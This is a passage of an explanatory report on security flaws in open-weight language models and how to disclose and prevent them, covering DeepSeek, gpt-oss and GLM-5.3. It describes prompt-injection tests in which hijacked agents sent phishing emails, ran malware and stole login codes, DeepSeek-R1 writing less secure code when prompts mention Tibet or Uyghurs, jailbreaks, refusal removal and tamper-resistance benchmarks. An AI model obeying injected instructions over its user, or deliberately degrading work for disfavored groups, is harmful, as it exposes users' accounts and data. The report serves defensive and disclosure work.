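A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, showed much the same bias, often more strongly. DeepSeek made it by training a Llama model on R1's answers, a method called distillation. Its weights come from Llama, so someone tracing R1's derivatives by comparing weights would miss it.

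### Hijacked agents

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models were the original R1; its May 2025 update, R1-0528; and V3.1, released that August. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

Testers try to hijack an agent by putting a prompt injection in the material it reads during an ordinary task. In an earlier experiment, CAISI used AgentDojo, a test environment that gives agents simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging and banking. With these, testers can see what a hijacked agent would do without risking anyone's real account.

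Agents using R1-0528 followed the attacker's instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents using the leading US models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. CAISI also tested openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, and R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models.

Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that, in the full evaluation, R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model sent none.

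Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' APIs. That can only be true of the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. The comparison still helps a company choose between a hosted American model and its own copy of R1. But the hosted models may have had extra filters, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

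*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later public contest that found a smaller problem. Participants tried to hijack many models, including DeepSeek V3.1. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, so V3.1's rate was lower. The contest's rates are not comparable with CAISI's, because contestants' attempts vary widely in quality and the contest tested V3.1, which cannot process images, on 29 behaviors instead of 37. But they are a reason not to assume that every American model is harder to hijack than every DeepSeek model.

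### Who heard about the flaws, and what they could do

CrowdStrike first gave its findings to The Washington Post, which published them in September 2025. OODA Loop's *AI firm DeepSeek writes less-secure code for groups China disfavors* describes them as "shared exclusively" with the newspaper. CrowdStrike published its own account on November 20. Neither that account nor CAISI's announcement mentions warning DeepSeek in advance.

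The newspaper's figures differed from the later ones. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports that the article found flaws in about 23% of ordinary answers and more than 42% of answers for projects linked to the Islamic State. Readers learned in September which subjects to worry about. The list of phrases and the test method, which a company would need to examine its own copy of the model, came out two months later.

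The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's incident monitor also covered the story, in *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), and classified it as harm that had already occurred. The machine-written explanation for this classification overstates what happened, because CrowdStrike ran an experiment and did not report an attack on anyone's software.

Deployers could act on the warning about R1's code without help from DeepSeek. They could remove political or geographical details from the system prompt when the task didn't require them, and review programs that R1 had already written. CrowdStrike advised companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they would use it, since general benchmarks would not reveal such a problem. Publication probably helped defenders more than attackers, who learned which organizations might have weak software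 but still had to find a security flaw in a particular program.

The hijacking warning was harder to act on because it gave overall rates, with no single phrase to avoid. A company could choose another model or take the usual precautions against prompt injection, such as limiting its agent's tools. A host could add a filter for its customers. DeepSeek could add one to its own service and use the findings in training its next model.

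Governments could also stop using the model. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped CAISI's report would win support for banning DeepSeek on government devices. Such a ban would be easy to apply to the DeepSeek app, but officials might miss a derivative model with a different name. CAISI's announcement also had a political purpose. It quoted the Secretary of Commerce calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That purpose does not make the measurements wrong, but deployers should rely on them rather than on the Secretary's statement.

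### Were DeepSeek's later models safer?

CAISI called R1-0528, the May update, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, more secure than both the original R1 and V3.1, the newest.

V3.1 was more capable than R1 and R1-0528. CAISI later published scores for all three in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real programming problems, R1 scored 25.4%, R1-0528 44.6% and V3.1 54.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the scores were 16.7%, 35.5% and 40.0%. Users therefore had good reasons unrelated to security to move to V3.1, and a hijacked agent could do more damage if it ran on the more capable model.

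When V3.1 came out, DeepSeek switched its existing API model names to the new model, so API customers moved to it whether or not they had compared it with the old one. A host would deliver a security fix the same way, but this switch moved customers to a less secure model.

In May, CAISI published an evaluation of the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek's 2026 model, V4-Pro, but it included no results for hijacking or jailbreaks. In July, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 for both, alongside GLM-5.2. These tests used newer attacks than those in 2025, so the results do not show whether V4 improved on R1-0528.

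*LITMUS* (2026), which tests whether attackers can make an agent take harmful actions on a real operating system, includes both V4-Pro and the earlier V3.2. Across the five categories, attacks succeeded 58% to 83% of the time against V4-Pro and 62% to 97% against V3.2. V4-Pro did better in three categories and worse in two, but most of the differences were within the margins of error, so this is weak evidence of any improvement.

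DeepSeek also left at least one publicly known flaw in V4-Pro, the V3.2 jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues reused. Under this jailbreak, the model answered biology, chemistry and programming questions nearly as well as it normally did.

For the code problem, CrowdStrike published its phrases but not its 50 tasks. Other researchers could run a similar test on V4-Pro with their own tasks, but a lower rate might be due to easier tasks. To rule that out, they would need to test R1 on their tasks too.

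### Did people stop using R1?

The available figures show how many people adopted new models, not how many gave up old ones. Ticong reports that V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. A person who downloads V3.1 may keep R1 running in another product.

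A better model does not always attract users quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested when it came out in November 2025, but it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own.

Some users of R1 could not easily move to its successors. V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly ten times as many as the distilled Llama model that CrowdStrike tested. A company that runs the distilled model on one small server would need much more hardware to run V3.1, or a replacement from another developer.

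Other organizations can also publish a corrected version. Ticong mentions DeepSeek-R1-Safe, made by Huawei and Zhejiang University, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better. But a press summary in the OECD monitor says it avoids politically sensitive topics. If political training caused the insecure code, as CrowdStrike suspects, more such training could make that flaw worse. The new version may fix R1 by Huawei's standards but still be a poor choice for a Tibetan organization that needs a website.

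### What an embargo can achieve without a patch

An embargo on a flaw in open weights cannot end with an automatic update, but it still gives people time to prepare. Hosts can build filters, the developer can include the attack in its next model's training, and hubs can draft notices to post on the day the flaw is published.

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that affects 100 products. Sixty run on hosting services that need 14 days to build a filter. Ten belong to deployers who protect themselves within a day of a public warning, and the other 30 belong to deployers who do nothing. The table shows exposure over the first 30 days in product-days, where one product-day means that attackers can exploit one product for one day. In every case, the hosts learn of the jailbreak on the first day.

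| Products | Published at once | 14-day embargo, attackers learn of the flaw when it ends | 14-day embargo, attackers already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on hosting services | 840 | 0 | 840 |
| 10 with careful deployers | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| 30 whose deployers do nothing | 900 | 480 | 900 |
| Total | 1,750 | 490 | 1,890 |

The embargo prevents most of the exposure if attackers don't yet know about the flaw, but if they already do, it only keeps the ten careful deployers uninformed for two weeks. The second column would be similar for ordinary software, except that automatic updates would also protect many of the last 30 products once the embargo ended.

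Once the hosts have their filters, a longer embargo helps only the deployers who do nothing, and only until an attacker finds the flaw independently. Attackers can search downloaded weights for flaws without being detected, so a researcher cannot tell how long the flaw will stay secret. Meanwhile, more companies adopt the model without knowing about it.

Open-weight models also have many hosts, and each one that receives the report could leak it. If 50 organizations receive it and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A researcher might therefore tell the developer, the hub and the few largest hosts first.

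Waiting for a successor model is harder to justify, because the successor may be months away, may still have the flaw, and won't replace existing copies. It makes more sense to agree on a publication date that gives the main hosts time to prepare their filters, and to publish earlier if someone is already using the attack. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerabilities, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a fix.

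A researcher can also publish in stages, first describing the danger and the available protection while withholding the jailbreak text. This would not work for CrowdStrike's finding, because deployers need to know the phrases to avoid them. That kind of flaw involves no attack text to keep secret and no filter that must be ready before disclosure, so an embargo mostly delays the warning.

### checkm8: an iPhone flaw that Apple could not patch

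Security researchers have faced an unfixable flaw before. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit that worked on every iPhone from the 4S to the 8 and X. It used a flaw in the boot ROM, the first code a phone runs when it starts. The factory writes this code into the chip permanently, so Apple could not correct it with an update. The chips in the iPhone XS and later models did not have the flaw.

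The warning still helped owners of older phones. An attacker needed physical access to the phone and a cable connection, and the changes disappeared after a restart. On phones with Apple's separate security processor, the attack did not reveal the passcode by itself. Owners could therefore restart a phone after getting it back from a border guard or repair shop, use a strong passcode and, if the risk was serious, buy a newer model. Publishing the conditions of the attack also let most people see that they had little to fear from strangers on the internet.

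According to axi0mX, the discovery began with a 2018 update in which Apple corrected a similar mistake in code it could change. The correction pointed to the weakness that remained in the permanent code. A developer who quietly corrects an open-weight model takes the same risk. If version 1.1 refuses an unusual kind of prompt that version 1.0 answers, attackers can learn from the difference and attack products still running version 1.0. Retraining changes many weights at once, so the clue is harder to find than a changed line of code, but attackers can compare the two models' answers without anyone's permission. Secrecy is therefore least reliable after the successor comes out, so the developer should publish the warning with the successor or before it.

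The comparison with phones is too optimistic in some ways. A file of weights does not wear out, while old iPhones break and people replace them. A deployer may not know which base model its product came from, while a phone's owner can look up the model number. A checkm8 attacker needs physical access to each phone, but one jailbreak can work on every public chatbot that uses the same model.

### Reporting the flaw through FLARE-AI

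A researcher who discovered the Tibet problem today would have to decide where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and accept reports only about the company's own products. The other eight accept reports about any developer's system but cover different kinds of problem. For example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA asks for security incidents, and CERT/CC asks for vulnerabilities. R1's insecure code is not an incident until it harms somebody, and it is an unusual vulnerability because no attacker has to send anything to the model.

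The forms also range from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allow anonymous reports, and eight coordinate with other organizations. Organizations that receive a report do not share it by default, so the researcher may have to fill in several forms to reach everyone affected.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to create one report for several recipients. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and their partners include Hugging Face, CERT/CC, the AI Incident Database, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The system works as follows:

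1. The researcher answers a few questions about the kind of problem, and the form then shows only the fields that apply. Six are compulsory.
2. The researcher describes the flaw, the affected system and the possible harm.
3. FLARE-AI produces a standardized report that software can read.
4. The researcher downloads it or chooses which organizations should receive it.

For R1, this could save several days of finding addresses and copying text. Hugging Face could use the report to prepare a notice, and CERT/CC could try to contact DeepSeek and the large hosts. But the paper does not name DeepSeek as a partner, and none of the seven developers consulted is a Chinese company. Many popular open-weight models come from China, so FLARE-AI needs Chinese developers to take part, or at least to publish a contact address that they monitor.

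The developers consulted also wanted more than a model's name, because one model can come in several versions and products. For an open-weight model, the report should give the file's hash, its precision and the software that ran it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision, so a tester who ran it at a different precision might get a somewhat different result.

### Notices on the model's page

Hugging Face can receive a report, but the uploader controls most of a model's page. DeepSeek could put a warning at the top of R1's page. Anyone else can propose a change or start a public discussion there, but visitors may never open it. Hugging Face already displays its own warnings about files that contain unsafe code. It could do the same for serious flaws in a model's behavior, after checking the evidence and giving the uploader a chance to reply.

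The "new_version" field on a model's page links to a newer model but doesn't show whether that model corrects anything. If R1-0528's page had used this field to point to V3.1, it would have sent people worried about hijacking to a less secure model. A "corrected in" field with a link to the test results would be more useful for security.

Neither kind of notice reaches software that downloads a model by name without opening its page. The Python Package Index, a site for sharing program components, partly solves this problem by letting a maintainer mark a release as "yanked" and give a reason. The standard installer then skips that release unless the user asks for that exact version, in which case it installs it and displays a warning. Model hubs could do something similar, and companies that need the old version could still use it. The warning would appear only at download, so a company that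 had already saved the weights would need to check for notices separately.

### Can model weights have a CVE number?

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives publicly known vulnerabilities numbers so that companies and scanners can use the same name for the same vulnerability. A vulnerability with no fix can still have a number, as checkm8 does (CVE-2019-8900).

The CVE program defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition doesn't exclude a file of weights, but most CVE numbers for AI flaws have gone to finished products. CVE-2025-32711, for example, covers a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose a company's data. CVE-2019-20634 comes closer to a flaw in a model. It covers a Proofpoint email filter whose published scores let attackers build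 a copy of its classifier and learn how to get past it.

A backdoor planted in the weights of a widely used model would be the strongest candidate for a CVE number. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a common program for compressing files, received CVE-2024-3094 in 2024, and planting one in a model would be much the same. The case for hijacking is less clear, because the damage depends on the tools that a product gives the model. CrowdStrike's finding is the weakest candidate, because the attacker exploits the program that R1 wrote, and if that program is a public product, the number would normally go to the program.

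Even if R1 had a CVE number, scanners would have trouble using it. A CVE record lists a product and its affected versions, but R1's flaw may also be present in hundreds of derivatives with other names and no common version numbers. A record for weights should therefore include file hashes and a way to test derivatives. If the CVE program declines to assign a number, the developer or the model hub can still publish an advisory with its own identifier.

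### Draft of an advisory

An advisory for ordinary software usually recommends installing the new version. When there is no fixed version, the advisory has to explain how to use the model despite the flaw or how to decide whether to stop using it. The draft advisory below covers CrowdStrike's finding as of November 2025.

| Item | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Summary | DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when its system prompt mentions certain groups or places. |
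| Confirmed in | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. [Hash and precision of each file.] |
| Not tested | Fine-tunes, merges, quantized copies and other distilled models. Treat them as affected until you have tested them. |
| Conditions | Mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, among others. No attacker is needed. |
| Evidence | 27.2% of answers vulnerable for an industrial control system in Tibet, 19% with no added phrase. An automatic judge with 91% accuracy scored them. |
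| Who may be harmed | Organizations that run the resulting programs, and the people whose data those programs hold. |
| Correction | None for existing copies. No later model has been shown to be free of the flaw. |
| What to do now | Remove these details from the system prompt if the task does not need them. Check new code for security holes, and recheck code that the model has already written. |
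| What remains | The model still writes some insecure code without these phrases. Mentions elsewhere, such as in a customer's files, may also have an effect. |
| How to test | Run the same tasks with and without the phrases, about 400 answers each. |
| History | Date of discovery, who received the report and when, contact address, date of the next review. |

A company might wrongly conclude from a small sample that its copy is safe. With 20 answers of each kind, it should expect about four vulnerable ones without the phrases and five with them, a difference too small to base a decision on. About 400 of each would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one CrowdStrike reported. A small company can't review 800 programs by hand, so the advisory should include the tasks and an automatic judge.

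The publisher also has to keep the advisory up to date. When DeepSeek releases another model, someone should run the same test on it and enter the result under "Correction", even if the result is bad. Makers of derivatives could add their results under "Confirmed in" or report that their model passed. The advisory should stay up after a corrected model appears, because people will still be running R1.

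## gpt-oss and GLM-5.3: searching for flaws before the weights are published

A developer can correct every copy of a model until it publishes the weights. OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai both used the time before release to look for dangers in a model. In 2025 OpenAI trained its gpt-oss model for harmful tasks to estimate the worst that an outsider could get from it. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model. OpenAI published its results in detail, but Z.ai has not reported what it found or changed.

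### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how well the released version refused harmful requests. An attacker can remove the refusals, so this test does not show how dangerous the model is without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed.

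*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find flaws in gpt-oss before publishing the weights. OpenAI removed the larger model's refusals and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered versions. It left out self-improvement, the third risk its safety rules cover, because the model was not close to a high level there.

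In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asks whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. To answer the first question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had judged to be below High. To answer the second, it compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

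On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory know-how and lower on everything else. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most tests another open-weight model scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. The exception was a new troubleshooting test, on which even the unaltered version clearly outscored the other open-weight models.

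In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model's score on professional hacking exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of open-source software, but would risk detection on a live system.

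SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang also gave feedback on the study. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field, and the company published the weights.

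### Limits of the worst-case test

OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so it underestimated their worst case and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. But it may have underestimated gpt-oss's worst case too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and simple tools, and did not add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. People can also combine the same weights with better tools and training methods in later years, so the estimate applies only to the methods of 2025.

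gpt-oss matched o3, but it may still have been close to the High threshold in biology. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology and chemistry. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of open-weight models could eventually reach a dangerous level even if each adds only a little to the last.

A capability test cannot reveal backdoors, memorized text or weakness to prompt injection, so a model that would be little help to a terrorist may still leak a customer's data. OpenAI tested the released model's refusals and related behavior separately, but Cisco's researchers jailbroke the smaller gpt-oss model in long conversations three months later.

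### What Z.ai did with two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Customers could already use the model through Z.ai's coding products and API. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that only vetted security partners could use the model's sensitive exploit functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

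The weights appeared on Hugging Face on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), Z.ai says it spent the two weeks after the August 14 announcement on a comprehensive safety evaluation. According to ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, the company says it also worked to harden the model. Neither these reports nor the model card, *GLM-5.3*, names a flaw that Z.ai found, a correction it made or the result of a safety test. The card has the same scores on three hacking benchmarks as the announcement, so the scores don't show whether Z.ai changed the model during those two weeks.

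GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3's license requires a security review if a company with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model as a service. This requirement applies to only a few very large hosts.

Z.ai also told Reuters that it screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and has trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring protect Z.ai's own service, but only the trained refusals are part of the downloaded file. By early October, people had published modified versions of GLM-5.3 without these refusals. Z.ai had acknowledged in August that it could not control how people modified or used the weights.

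The delay may have helped other software makers. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai's systems had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. At the announcement, 53 were public, and the rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Anyone with the weights could search the same projects and might find the same vulnerabilities. Two weeks is a short time for repairs, since even CERT/CC's usual embargo lasts 45 days. Z.ai could have held the weights until the most serious vulnerabilities were repaired, which would have given the delay a clear purpose and end.

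The delay also did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model in the series with 320 billion parameters. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released its weights under the MIT license during the wait. A delay's effect depends partly on which attackers it holds back, which is the subject of *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

### Why a test of the unaltered model can be too low

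Z.ai's hacking scores measure GLM-5.3 as the company trained it. They do not show what the model could do if an attacker trained it further, which OpenAI tried to estimate for gpt-oss.

The difference can be large. For example, Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model and changed only the later training. The score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks on real vulnerabilities, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 solved 39 of 869 tasks within six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 130. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so in principle another company with enough skill and money could have made the same improvement. Testing the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 as released would not have revealed how much further training could increase it.

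OpenAI's extra training added almost nothing to gpt-oss's hacking ability. The team thinks this is because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools and complete long tasks, and because most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Z.ai was also a large developer, trained its model across many tasks, and may have spent far more than the attacker OpenAI had in mind. Still, the two results show that a small gain from extra training on one developer's model does not predict the gain on another's.

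### A search for each kind of flaw

To find flaws besides dangerous capabilities, a developer has to look for each kind separately. The table outlines a possible search, based on the cases above.

| Flaw | How to look for it before release | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Train a private copy for the worst case and compare it with models people already have | Filter the data and retrain, or keep the model behind an API |
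| Jailbreak | Hold long conversations, repeat failed attempts and try every jailbreak known from earlier models | Train against the successful techniques and supply a filter |
| Prompt injection | Give the model simulated tools and hide instructions in what it reads | Train it to ignore them and advise deployers which tools to restrict |
| Backdoor | Scan the weights and compare the model with versions saved earlier in training | Go back to a version from before the backdoor |
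| Memorized text | Calculate the probability of passages from the training data, with short and long openings | Remove or reduce the passages and retrain |
| Adversarial input | Make small changes to texts or pictures and look for errors | Train on the altered examples |
| Insecure generated code | Request the same programs with different background details and check them for holes | Train on corrected programs |

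The developer can do some of this better than any outsider. Cooper and colleagues had to guess which books a model might have memorized, while a developer can search its training data for repeated passages and phone numbers, then test whether the model has memorized them. If the developer has saved earlier versions of the model, it can test those to find out when a backdoor appeared and examine the training data from that point.

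The timing of the search matters because some flaws take longer to fix than others. A few weeks may be enough to train a model against a new jailbreak, but reliably removing a memorized book requires a new base model, which Z.ai could hardly have trained in two weeks. Developers therefore have to search the training data for personal details and dangerous material before the main training.

A search that finds nothing is some evidence against common flaws but very little against rare ones. If 1% of a certain kind of request would trigger a flaw, the chance that 300 independent tests with such requests all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Sending many more requests does little to reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the tester needs to examine the weights.

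Corrections can also create new flaws, so the developer should repeat the main tests on the final file. OpenAI ran its worst-case test on a nearly final version. The difference probably matters little for an estimate of general capability, but the last round of training could introduce a backdoor.

### Quantized copies and typical fine-tunes

Many users will not run the version the developer tested. By September 6, nine days after the release, GLM-5.3's page on Hugging Face listed 37 quantized copies and 3 fine-tunes. According to KIberblick, running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory. Because the model has 753 billion parameters, a copy that fits in that much memory can use at most about 2.3 bits per weight, compared with 8 in Z.ai's official release.

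A developer can predict which formats people will use from the copies of its previous model. Before the release, it can make copies of the new model in those formats and test them for every flaw in the table. If the tests include the affected behavior, they would catch backdoors that appear only after quantization and unwanted text that rounding brings back. If the developer then publishes the tested copies with their hashes, users don't have to rely on copies made by volunteers.

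Fine-tunes are harder to predict, but a developer can make a few common types, such as those for programming, general instructions and a company's documents. If a few hours of ordinary fine-tuning weaken the model's refusals, the developer can change the model's training before release or publish refusal examples for others to add to their own data.

### Auditors who have the weights

An outside auditor with API access can try jailbreaks and prompt injections, but needs the weights to measure memorization precisely, scan for backdoors or test fine-tunes. A developer worried about leaks can let auditors work on its own computers.

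The auditors also need enough time. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 only after its release on June 16, and it completed its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. It found that the model helped with cyberattacks, as described earlier, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. GLM-5.3 has the same base model, so an auditor could have started by checking for these weaknesses. But if CAISI needed most of the 22 days, a full assessment would not have fitted into Z.ai's two weeks.

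Nobody has reported whether Z.ai's security partners received the weights or only restricted access to a service. They were well placed to judge how useful the model was for finding security holes, but without the weights they could have done little to rule out a backdoor.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model has never learned a dangerous subject, removing its refusals gives an attacker much less. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on 6.9-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch. Most of the team works at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

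The researchers used biology questions that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. They looked for documents on these subjects in two steps:

1. A program searched every document for suspicious terms and kept the documents with fewer than two. This cleared about 92% of the main training data.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

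The first step is fast because it only looks for words, so the whole process used less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second step and removed every document the first had flagged. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge already in a model, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best earlier methods.

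O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. They think good data would be the greater obstacle, because creating the harmless research dataset and its test questions cost over $200,000. They don't know how much data an attacker would need.

The filter cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question. An AI agent with a search engine could find such passages itself. A person who can find the passage may not need the model, which makes this weakness less serious. Adding one of the earlier methods helped, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together.

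Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behavior. When other teams removed offensive and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime almost anywhere. Filtering is therefore a poor defense against jailbreaks and prompt injections, but it can reduce what an attacker learns from a successful jailbreak. It is probably harder to use against hacking ability, because ordinary programming and fixing security holes require much of the same knowledge.

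OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company removed some hazardous biology text and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. With their refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. The reduction may have been too mild, since a model can still learn from half the data. *Deep Ignorance* also used small models without chat training and measured their knowledge mainly with short questions and answers. No one has tested whether strict filtering would work as well on a model the size of gpt-oss.

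### Safeguards that are supposed to survive tampering

Other researchers have tried to train models so that attackers cannot easily remove their refusals. In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented a method called TAR and described it as the first to prove robust in the paper's tests. That December, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published a critique of such claims, which found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's other abilities. They also showed that small changes in how a tester sets up an attack can determine whether a safeguard appears to last. A developer who tests only one setup may therefore publish the weights with a protection that fails when someone else tries another.

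In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test to reduce this problem. They tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, some deliberate and some that can happen by accident in ordinary fine-tuning. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and reported the worst result. A judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

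The team counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test, because tampering can ruin a model. One version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters looked very harmful after the most extreme tampering. But its score on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%, so although it would have agreed to almost anything, it would have given very little help.

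With the condition in place, every model's worst score was above 0.74. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls them 21 of the most popular models, which is misleading. Researchers made five of them by adding special defenses to the same Llama 3 model, and none of the 21 has more than 8 billion parameters. But in smaller tests, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B reached 0.88 and 0.93, so larger models do not seem to be safer.

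TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one. A developer would probably not publish a model that had lost so much of its ability. Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defenses to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

Some defenses did better against a much weaker attack, a short round of training in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After the team adjusted a defense called Booster, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for a Llama model. Such a defense could help companies whose fine-tuning data accidentally contains some harmful text, even though a determined attacker would get past it.

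*TamperBench* tested only defenses that make a model refuse, so its results do not apply to data filtering. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from the team that developed the filter. Given the history of TAR, other researchers should try to break this defense too, including with simple methods. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that attacks that involve no fine-tuning can get past safeguards designed to resist it, raising the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

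For now, a developer should base its decision on what the model can do without its refusals, as OpenAI did in its worst-case test.

### A public contest after the release

On the day it published gpt-oss, OpenAI announced a public red-teaming contest, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find flaws. The contest ran for about three weeks on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, with $500,000 in prizes. Participants looked for previously unknown flaws in the smaller gpt-oss model, such as deceiving the user or misusing tools, and each could submit up to five. OpenAI promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the confirmed findings.

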